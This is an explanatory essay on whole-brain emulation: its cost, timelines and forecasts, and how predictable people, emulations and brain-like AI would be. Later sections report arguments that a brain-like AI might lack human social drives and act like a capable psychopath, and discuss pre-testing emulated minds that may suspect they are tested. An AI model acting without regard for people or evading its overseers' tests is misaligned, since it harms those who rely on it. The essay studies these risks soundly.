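Imaging a human brain would be a huge industrial job. According to the Wellcome estimate, 20 electron microscopes running day and night could scan a mouse brain in five years. A human brain has 2,000 to 2,800 times the volume, so scanning one in ten years would take at least 20,000 microscopes. Researchers could instead use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until the details are visible under cheaper light microscopes. This method can also show which molecules are present, including a distinctive mix of proteins in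 each neuron, which would remove much of the need for tracing. But a human brain expanded 24-fold in every direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh around 19 tonnes.

Schons thinks a first mouse connectome could cost $200 million to $300 million if automated proofreading works, and later ones $50 million to $75 million, or about a dollar per neuron. At a dollar per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which is expensive but far less than $8.6 trillion.

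### What it would take to run the model

Computing hardware is a smaller obstacle than mapping the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest graphics processors on sale in 2025, which hold 288 gigabytes each. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre.

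Speed is harder to achieve, because the processors have to keep exchanging signals. The human-sized model from Fudan University took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, even with simple point neurons. At that rate, simulating a year of experience would take 120 years.

More detailed neuron models would also need more parameters. A model of a single neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which comes to 4.3 quadrillion for a human brain. A data centre could store that many, but researchers would first have to find their values.

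### Why living brains are harder to measure than dead ones

Once researchers have preserved a dead brain, they can divide it among thousands of microscopes and work on it for decades, so they can scale up the mapping of structure with enough money. But to record a living brain, they have to measure all the neurons while they are firing, without harming the person.

Light microscopy can't do this in a person. Even in a mouse, microscopes can pick out single neurons only in about the outermost 1.5 millimetres of the brain, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. The usual method also requires genetically altering neurons so that they glow when active, which is not currently ethically acceptable in people.

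Electrodes reach deeper but record few cells. During brain operations, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a thin silicon probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each electrode recorded one neuron, recording every neuron in a brain would take about 84 million implants. Inserting even one electrode array damages some tissue.

Schons estimates that a single frame from a perfect camera, showing a human brain in enough detail to pick out its neurons, would take up about 100 terabytes. At 100 frames per second, three hours of recording would take up roughly 100 exabytes. He expects recordings of a whole mouse brain to be decades away, and thinks those of a human brain could take centuries or prove impossible.

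As with a mouse, researchers would therefore have to infer from their structure what most of the neurons do. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that a synapse's size predicts its strength in a mouse's somatosensory cortex. Schons hopes that a machine-learning program could discover many such relationships, much as the transcription program Whisper learned to turn speech into text from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts.

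Such a program would need many training examples in which researchers had recorded neurons and then mapped the same ones. It would also have to work in parts of the brain where nobody had recorded anything. It would have to generalize even further for human brains, because most of its training examples would have to come from animals or small pieces of human tissue. Neuromodulators can also make the same wiring behave differently from one hour to the next, so predicting one typical pattern of activity would not be enough.

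Researchers can test the idea on worms, flies and fish by withholding some recordings from the program and checking whether it predicts them. Fiete thinks early models based on connectomes show promise, but they have relied on existing knowledge of what a circuit is for, which nobody has for most of a human brain. Schons himself calls the approach unproven and says it might fail entirely, though he considers it the most promising one.

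### What the forecasters expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked participants when they expected someone to have emulated the brain of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
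| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median participant thus thought that a human emulation would probably not exist by 2100. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a rough estimate of a 30% chance by then. Participants had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the answers are less precise than they look.

They are also hard to reconcile with the answers about what is possible in theory. Someone who is 90% sure that an emulation will exist by 2200 can't consistently be only 62% sure that one could be built even with recordings from the same brain. Some participants may have expected builders to have better data than the question described, and the medians may come from different people. Or many participants may not have thought much about dates. In written comments, some called their answers to other questions "wild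 speculation".

Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The invitation described the survey as about the neuroscience of memory and didn't mention emulation, so it probably didn't attract an unusual number of emulation enthusiasts.

Schons is more optimistic, and even his latest date for a human emulation is earlier than the survey's median. With generous funding and no major setbacks, he expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. His more cautious estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts the human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. These dates are his own, not those of his co-authors on the 2025 report.

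He knows the technology well, but he also wants to attract money and talent to a small field, and his dates assume that the money comes. The survey participants had to allow for the possibility that it wouldn't. His optimistic date for the mouse also leaves little room for delay, because researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse's wiring, according to the McGovern Institute.

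In May 2026 the Allen Institute said that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that emulations of a fly and a zebrafish could take three to eight years. The institute was reporting on work that Schons led and one of its own scientists co-authored, so its statement is not independent support for him. Schons gives the same three to eight years for a small brain, if someone invests $100 million or more. A convincing emulation of a fly or fish by the mid-2030s would be a good reason to take the earlier human dates seriously. If there is still no convincing emulation of a worm by then, the survey's dates may be too early as well.

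On this evidence, a human brain emulation this century is possible but probably less likely than not. The claim that one is unlikely soon is much easier to defend, since even Schons's best case is more than 20 years away.

### Could AI close the gap sooner?

The emulation claim assumes that neuroscientists will not fill the gaps in their knowledge soon. AI is the best reason to doubt this, because it has already made some seemingly hopeless work practical. Schons reports that in 2022, tracing the neurons in a scan of a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics processors 226 years. With newer programs and processors, it would take one or two years.

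Tracing suits AI well because the images already exist and people can check the results. But most of the data AI would need to learn to infer function from structure do not exist. Schons suggests recording two cubic millimetres of brain in each animal for about ten hours, then mapping the same tissue, and reviewing the plan after 10, 25 and 50 animals, though nobody knows whether 50 would be enough. He thinks the price could fall to between $500,000 and $5 million per cubic millimetre, so 50 animals would cost $50 million to $500 million.

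A very capable AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it could not make a mouse grow up faster. To see how synapses change over a month of learning, researchers have to wait a month. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that fails to label an important molecule has to start again with another animal. These delays might add up to years rather than decades if laboratories ran many experiments in parallel, but somebody would have to build and pay for the laboratories. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, while Apple spent 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

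Anyone who hopes that AI will bring emulation much closer is therefore assuming that the missing knowledge can be worked out from measurements laboratories can make, and that someone will pay for those measurements on a far larger scale than today. Neither assumption is unreasonable, and a person who accepts both should expect an emulation well before 2125.

### Would an emulation come before other human-level AI?

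A human brain emulation will probably not arrive before human-level AI. Language models already outperform people at many cognitive tasks, as Schons points out, while nobody has produced a convincing emulation of even a worm. Forecasts of human-level AI range from a few years to several decades away, partly because people define it differently, but many are for dates before the late 2040s.

We can put a limit on the chance that emulation wins. Choose any year T. If an emulation comes first, then either it exists by T or other human-level AI still doesn't exist at T. So

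P(emulation first) ≤ P(emulation by T) + P(no other human-level AI by T)

The median participant in the survey gave human brain emulation a 10% chance by 2075. Suppose someone agrees and also thinks there is an 80% chance of another kind of human-level AI by then. They should give emulation at most a 30% chance of coming first, which is the 10% chance that it arrives by 2075 plus the 20% chance that the other kind of AI has not.

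Faster neuroscience would raise the first term. But if the speed-up depends on AI that can do most of a neuroscientist's thinking, then human-level AI of another kind has arguably already arrived. Emulation would be most likely to come first if AI progress stalled for decades, but then neuroscientists would lack much of the AI help that makes the early dates plausible.

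## Whether a brain copy or a brain-like AI would be predictable

If another kind of human-level AI arrives before any brain emulation, the first machine with a mind like ours may borrow from the brain without copying one. People who ask whether such a machine would be predictable usually compare it with a human, which is only useful if we know how well anyone can predict humans.

### How well researchers can predict people

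Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, had 160 teams compete to predict how children's lives would turn out. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams knew what the study had recorded from each child's birth to age nine, and they had to predict six facts about the child or the family at age 15. The organisers scored the forecasts on families whose results they had held back, using

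R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecasts) / (squared errors from guessing the average every time)

An R² score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than guessing the average for everybody. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best entries scored about 0.23 for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and 0.19 for school grades. No entry scored above 0.06 on the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's unemployment. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9 times the error from guessing the average, so thousands of survey answers reduced the error in forecasting grades by only 10%. A specialist's simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

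Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each, in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were fairly predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But the best model was usually only slightly better than one with a single variable, with a median gain in R² of 0.01. Measures that combine several survey answers were slightly easier to predict than other outcomes, as one would expect if random errors partly cancel. The preprint uses standard methods and data from only half of the families, so newer AI methods or more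 data may do better.

To find out why grades were so hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the average squared error into two parts:

error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is everything on record about a child, Y is the child's later grade average, and f(X) is the forecast. The first part is how much later grade averages vary among children with identical records, and no analysis of the same records can reduce it. The second part is how far the forecast is from the true average for children with that record, which a better method or more data can reduce.

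The first part can come from later events, as it did for a boy whom the researchers call Charles. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and by the term whose grades were counted he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother brought him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Even a perfect scan of Charles's brain at age nine would not have shown that he would later move to the basement. An emulation that lived an ordinary life would be unpredictable in the same way, however well its makers understood it.

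These low scores don't mean that people behave erratically, because R² measures how much a forecast improves on predicting the average for everyone. If 6% of families are evicted in a given period, a forecaster who gives every family a 6% chance has an R² of 0. Yet someone who predicts that any particular family won't be evicted will be right 94% of the time.

### Predicting the next choice or answer

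Forecasts over a few minutes do better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gave a language model extra training on 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play next. They called the result Centaur and tested it on people it had not seen in training. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, its score over n choices is

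L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

and a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks averaged 0.56. We can convert these scores into typical probabilities by calculating e^(−L), which gives about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. For a choice between two options, a coin toss would give 50%. Centaur is clearly the better forecaster, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about what a person will do next.

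Some of that doubt may be unavoidable. In the two-step task, one of the experiments, people choose between options whose chances of reward keep changing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that this task has no human score to use as a benchmark, like the share of correct answers in a quiz, so it compares Centaur with another model of human choices instead. Beating that model doesn't show how close Centaur comes to the best possible forecast.

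*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour, not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought and could be trained on behaviour from almost any source. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less for forecasting, because a model can predict people's choices without working as people do, but it is a reason to be careful with Centaur's predictions in situations unlike the experiments. Centaur simulates human choices, so its success is not evidence about whether a brain can be emulated.

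Researchers have also tried to predict particular people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used an AI to interview about 1,000 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and the model gets 68% right, the model scores 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

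*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that stand-ins of this kind scored 0.83 on a large survey of social attitudes when the model had only the interview, and 0.86 when it also had survey answers. A model that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the two-hour interview added less than one might expect. The score was 0.80 for personality questions and 0.66 for economic games, in which people make decisions about money. What people say about themselves seems easier to predict than how they play such games.

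An AI stand-in for a person, or "digital twin", can also score well without capturing how people differ. If a thousand people are asked whether they would like a pay rise and whether they would like a parking fine, a twin that gives everyone the average answer will do very well, because the two questions are so different, but it won't show which person is unusual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore took one question at a time and checked whether people who scored higher on it also had twins that scored higher. The correlation was modest, about the same as between height and intelligence. Twins with detailed information still did better than simpler personas, whose correlation was 0.145. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI respondents can get averages about right but distort how much people vary, and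 that the order of the questions or options can change their answers.

So "as predictable as a human" can mean very different things. A forecaster who knows someone can be fairly sure of many of her opinions, somewhat better than chance at predicting her next move in a strange game, and often hardly better than a guess based on the average at predicting how her life will look in six years. An engineer who promises that a machine will be as predictable as a person therefore promises little about the long run. Other people are tolerable to live with mostly because nearly all of them avoid certain acts, and a machine could be as predictable as a person on all these tests without sharing that restraint.

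### Would a faithful copy be familiar?

Advocates of emulation argue that we would find a faithful emulation of a person easier to predict than any other AI, because we already know what people are like. We have years of practice at guessing what will offend a colleague or tempt a friend, and that practice should still be useful because an emulation would have the same internal causes as a human brain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses this as one reason to prefer emulations to AI designed from scratch, though he doubts how strong a reason it is, since nobody has experience of what a digitised human mind can do.

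One test of Centaur used an earlier study in which people had to predict the behaviour of either human players or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player only 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues say the people in the original study showed a similar pattern. Experience with human beings evidently helps to predict human beings but can be a poor guide to anything else, so an emulation would be easier to predict if it behaved like a human being.

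But our experience is with people who have bodies, sleep at night and exist only once. On very fast hardware, an emulation might run 300 times faster than a brain and live through six years in about a week. A supervisor returning from a week's holiday would then have to predict its behaviour from six-year-old data, like the teams who tried to predict children's grades. The largest brain models now run far slower than real time, so this is a problem for later machines.

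Nobody has experience with a person who can be copied a thousand times. If a swindler offers the same bribe to a thousand different employees of a company, some will refuse and some will report it. A thousand copies of one employee, all in the same state, might all accept. If the company had expected that employee to refuse, it would be wrong about every copy, and its errors wouldn't cancel out as they do with different people.

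Isolation could change an emulation too. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, healthy students lay in a quiet room with their sight and touch restricted, and many began to see things that weren't there. Few lasted more than a few days. An emulation with a crude virtual body and nobody to talk to might fare worse, and its family's knowledge of how it used to behave at home would be little help in predicting what it would do.

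An emulation might also be able to edit itself. Coffee relieves tiredness temporarily, but an emulated person might find the setting that makes him tired and turn it down permanently. He could then do the same with boredom or guilt. After a few such changes, people who had known him for years might be no better at predicting him than strangers.

These objections are weaker against an emulation that runs at normal speed, has company and can't alter itself. But its makers would have to give up much of its usefulness to meet those conditions, and a competitor might not meet them. The argument from familiarity is sound for an emulation that lives roughly as a person does, and it gets weaker the more the emulation's life differs from a person's.

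### Trying it on a copy first

Because an emulation is software, engineers could also save its complete state, run a copy through a simulation of tomorrow's meeting, and see what it does, which no one can do with a living person. If the inputs and random numbers are the same too, the original will do exactly what the copy did, because chaos has no difference to amplify. This holds even if the copy suspects it is being tested, since the original will have the same suspicion in the real meeting.

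Engineers would need to take some care to make the runs identical. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. When thousands of processors add up the inputs to a neuron, the order may vary from run to run. In a chaotic network, such a difference could make two runs diverge, so the program would have to add the inputs in the same order every time.

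The inputs are a much bigger problem. The other people at the meeting are not software, and the engineers don't know what they will say. If a client asks an unexpected question, the trial run no longer predicts the emulation's words, and from then on the two histories separate. The engineers could instead run many trials with different random numbers and different guesses about the client. If the emulation accepts the client's offer in 83 of 100 trials, they can put the chance at 83%, with a standard error of

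√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points. That doesn't include any error in their guesses about the client. But it would let them measure how close a decision is to a tie, which outsiders can rarely do with a living person.

Trial runs could also be morally wrong. If an emulation can suffer, so can the copies that are put through a hundred variations of a distressing situation.

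Copies that live different lives become different people, much as identical twins do, except that the copies start with all their memories in common. If one copy of a doctor works in a hospital and another in a prison, each learns from different patients, and its synapses change accordingly. Watching one is an excellent way to predict the other after an hour, but after ten years it might help about as much as knowing a brother or sister would. An engineer who wanted to predict the prison doctor would have to save a fresh copy of that doctor instead of relying on the original scan.

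### Aaronson's uncopyable details

All this assumes that someone can copy what matters in a living brain. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores the possibility that quantum mechanics might prevent it. The no-cloning theorem says that no physical process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Its proof relies on the fact that quantum processes are linear, which means that what a process does to a combination of two states is the same combination of what it does to each. Suppose that a machine could copy two different states, a and b, onto a blank:

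a · blank → a · a
b · blank → b · b

Leaving out the constants that keep probabilities adding up to 1, linearity determines what the machine does to the combination a + b:

(a + b) · blank → a · a + b · b

But a real copy would be

(a + b) · (a + b) = a · a + a · b + b · a + b · b

The two results differ, so a machine that copies both a and b correctly must fail on their combination.

Aaronson asks whether human choices could depend on states like these. He is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability than ordinary chance. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds exactly, and weather forecasters can give reliable odds despite chaos. Aaronson reserves the word "freedom" for cases in which outside observers can't even find reliable odds. He calls it "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from uncertainty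 that no one can put a number on. He says he is sceptical of his own picture and claims only that it is sensible and testable.

For the picture to be true, some quantum states that affect the brain would need to have odds that nobody could know. Aaronson calls these states freebits and suggests that they might go back to the initial state of the universe. The brain would then have to amplify them until they affected a decision, for instance through a single ion channel that opens or stays shut. Chaos could amplify them, since the effects of a single extra spike can spread through a circuit. Finally, there must be no coarser description of the brain, such as its spikes and synaptic strengths, that someone could read without destroying the brain and that would give the right odds for what the person does.

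The idea seems weakest on that last condition. Modellers already replace the random failures of synapses with random number generators, and nothing they have measured so far suggests that the failures lack stable odds. But nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain, so the question is open. Aaronson accepts that his picture would be refuted if human brains turned out to be as predictable as digital computers with random number generators.

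An emulation would be that kind of computer. Engineers could copy it perfectly, rerun it and calculate the probabilities of its choices, whether or not Aaronson is right about the person it came from. If he is right, the emulation might make different choices from the original, and nobody could say how often. He also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for a person in conversation. Quantum limits on copying would hinder only the first task, so they don't support the claim that a brain-like AI would be unpredictable.

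### Errors that change character

The first emulations would probably contain mistakes. Some would be obvious, such as an emulation being unable to speak or remember its name. An error that changed what the person wanted but left their intelligence intact would be harder to notice.

People with Parkinson's disease often take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the neuromodulator dopamine. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating in 17.1% of those who took these drugs and 6.9% of those who did not. The wiring of these patients' brains had not suddenly changed, and most could talk and reason as before. In an emulation, a small error in how strongly cells respond to dopamine might have a similar effect.

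In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a man who had lost part of his frontal lobes in tumour surgery. Afterwards he lost one job after another, went bankrupt after a bad business venture, and could spend hours deciding where to eat. An examiner would have predicted a successful life from his intelligence test scores alone, which were still very high.

Independent errors in single neurons would mostly average out. But if a modeller gets the strength of one receptor type wrong, every cell with that receptor will be wrong in the same direction. Neuromodulators, which most models still leave out, are a likely source of such shared errors. Zanichelli and colleagues do not address whether an emulation would keep the original's personality.

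Mistakes in the rules for how synapses change could take longer to show. An emulation might talk like the original on its first day and then, over several months, learn too much from each disappointment and become fearful or bitter.

Engineers correcting an emulation would also be more likely to preserve the person's abilities than their character. They can check in minutes whether the emulation does arithmetic or recognises a face, and adjust the model until it succeeds. It is much harder to check whether it will keep a promise that it would gain by breaking. As with the lobster's stomach rhythm, many different settings might pass all the quick tests, and the engineers would have no reason to choose the one that preserved the person's honesty.

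A flawed emulation could still be predictable, just as a compulsive gambler is in some ways easier to predict than other people. But people who knew the original might confidently predict the wrong behaviour. The best safeguard would be to record how the person behaved in many situations over a long period before the scan, then put the emulation through the same situations. Few people would have such a record, and it wouldn't cover temptations they had never faced.

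### Human learning without human drives

A brain-like AI could differ from us more deeply than a flawed copy would, because its makers might never try to give it human motives. Byrnes makes this argument in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which divides the brain into two systems. The larger includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it learns nearly everything from experience. The smaller consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Some of its inborn circuits make sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant, and he believes others underlie social feelings such as compassion, envy and the wish for other people's respect.

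On this view, what an adult wants depends on what the smaller system rewarded while the larger one was learning. Engineers who discovered how the larger system learns could give it any rewards they liked, such as profit or the number of tasks finished. They might not be able to copy our social drives, because nobody knows how the circuits behind them work. They could end up with a machine that learns and plans as well as a person but has never cared what anyone thinks of it. Byrnes compares such a machine to highly capable psychopaths, whose existence suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on compassion.

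A critic could reply that language models have no hypothalamus and still behave in recognisably human ways most of the time. They learned this from human writing, so a brain-like AI that grew up among people might learn it too. Byrnes thinks the two cases differ. Developers train a language model to continue human text, so imitation is built into the task, whereas a brain-like learner would imitate people only when doing so got it something it wanted. A child copies her parents partly because she wants to be like them, and that wish may itself be one of the inborn drives. Whether Byrnes or the critic is right may depend on how developers combine the two kinds of training, and nobody has built a machine that could test this.

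Another reply is that unfamiliar motives needn't make behaviour unpredictable. People predict dogs quite well, though a dog's drives differ from ours. A machine with two or three simple rewards might even be easier to understand than a person with dozens of conflicting ones. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a clever machine could think of many plans that people wouldn't, while a dog can think of few. The machine might also come to want something other than the reward itself, as people who like sweetness have learned to want artificial sweeteners with almost no sugar.

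So Byrnes's argument implies that we couldn't predict a brain-like AI by asking what we would do in its place, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be unpredictable in general. Its makers would have to learn its habits by observing it, as they do with other AI, and they couldn't assume that it would refrain from what nearly all people refrain from.

### What a partial understanding of the brain could build

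A brain-like AI may require much less neuroscience than a copy of a brain. Its engineers need only some of the brain's methods and can fill the gaps with whatever works, as engineers did with convolutional networks. So our ignorance about the brain, which makes an emulation unlikely, doesn't make a brain-like AI equally unlikely.

Bostrom argued in 2014 that funding brain emulation research for the sake of safety could have the opposite effect. Suppose a faithful emulation would be the safest form of advanced AI, a wholly artificial design would be riskier, and an AI built from half-understood parts of the brain would be the most dangerous. Emulation research might then lead to the most dangerous kind, because the parts become usable before the whole brain can be emulated.

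A simple model shows what this depends on. Let p be the chance that extra research leads to an emulation first, and 1 − p the chance that it leads to a brain-like AI first. If the emulation would bring a benefit B compared with doing nothing, and the brain-like AI a harm H, the research is worthwhile only if

p · B > (1 − p) · H, or p > H / (B + H)

The chance that an emulation comes first has to exceed one half if the benefit and the harm are equally large, but only one tenth if the benefit is nine times the harm. Someone who thinks an emulation is very unlikely to come first would need to expect a benefit many times larger than the harm.

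In 2026 some writers on AI risk went further and argued that emulation research is harmful on balance. They expect knowledge of the brain to arrive piece by piece, since some cells, regions and timescales are much easier to study than others. An unfinished project could still discover a powerful learning rule or an accurate model of a neuron, and AI companies would be quick to use it. Those companies want useful parts, but nobody can trust an emulation's values until nearly all of its parts are faithfully human. The writers also warn against using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation. The filled-in parts would make it more capable without making it more human, so it might resemble a person for half a minute and then gradually become less like one. The work would be hard to keep secret, because a full emulation would take many people many years.

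This argument depends on AI companies still having something important to learn from the brain. So far they have taken rather little from neuroscience, and AI has improved very quickly without it. If that continues, emulation research will do less harm than these writers fear, but it may also do less good, because the emulation will arrive after the machines it was meant to replace. The writers answer that companies have borrowed little because neuroscientists have had little to offer, and that this would change as an emulation came closer. That is plausible, but it can't be checked until an emulation is closer.

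Others hope the same research will make AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention people who expect it to lead to AI with an architecture like ours, which might be easier to align with human values. If Byrnes is right, an AI that resembles us only in its learning machinery won't be easier to align, because its values will depend on its drives. He has still argued for mapping brains, partly because a wiring diagram of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help researchers work out how our social drives operate.

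Whether the hope or the fear is better founded may therefore depend on which parts of the brain researchers understand first. The large maps of mouse and human brain tissue made so far are of the cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the brain's learning system. Funders who want safer AI could pay for maps of the deeper regions instead. But even a company that knew exactly how human compassion works could leave it out of its AI.
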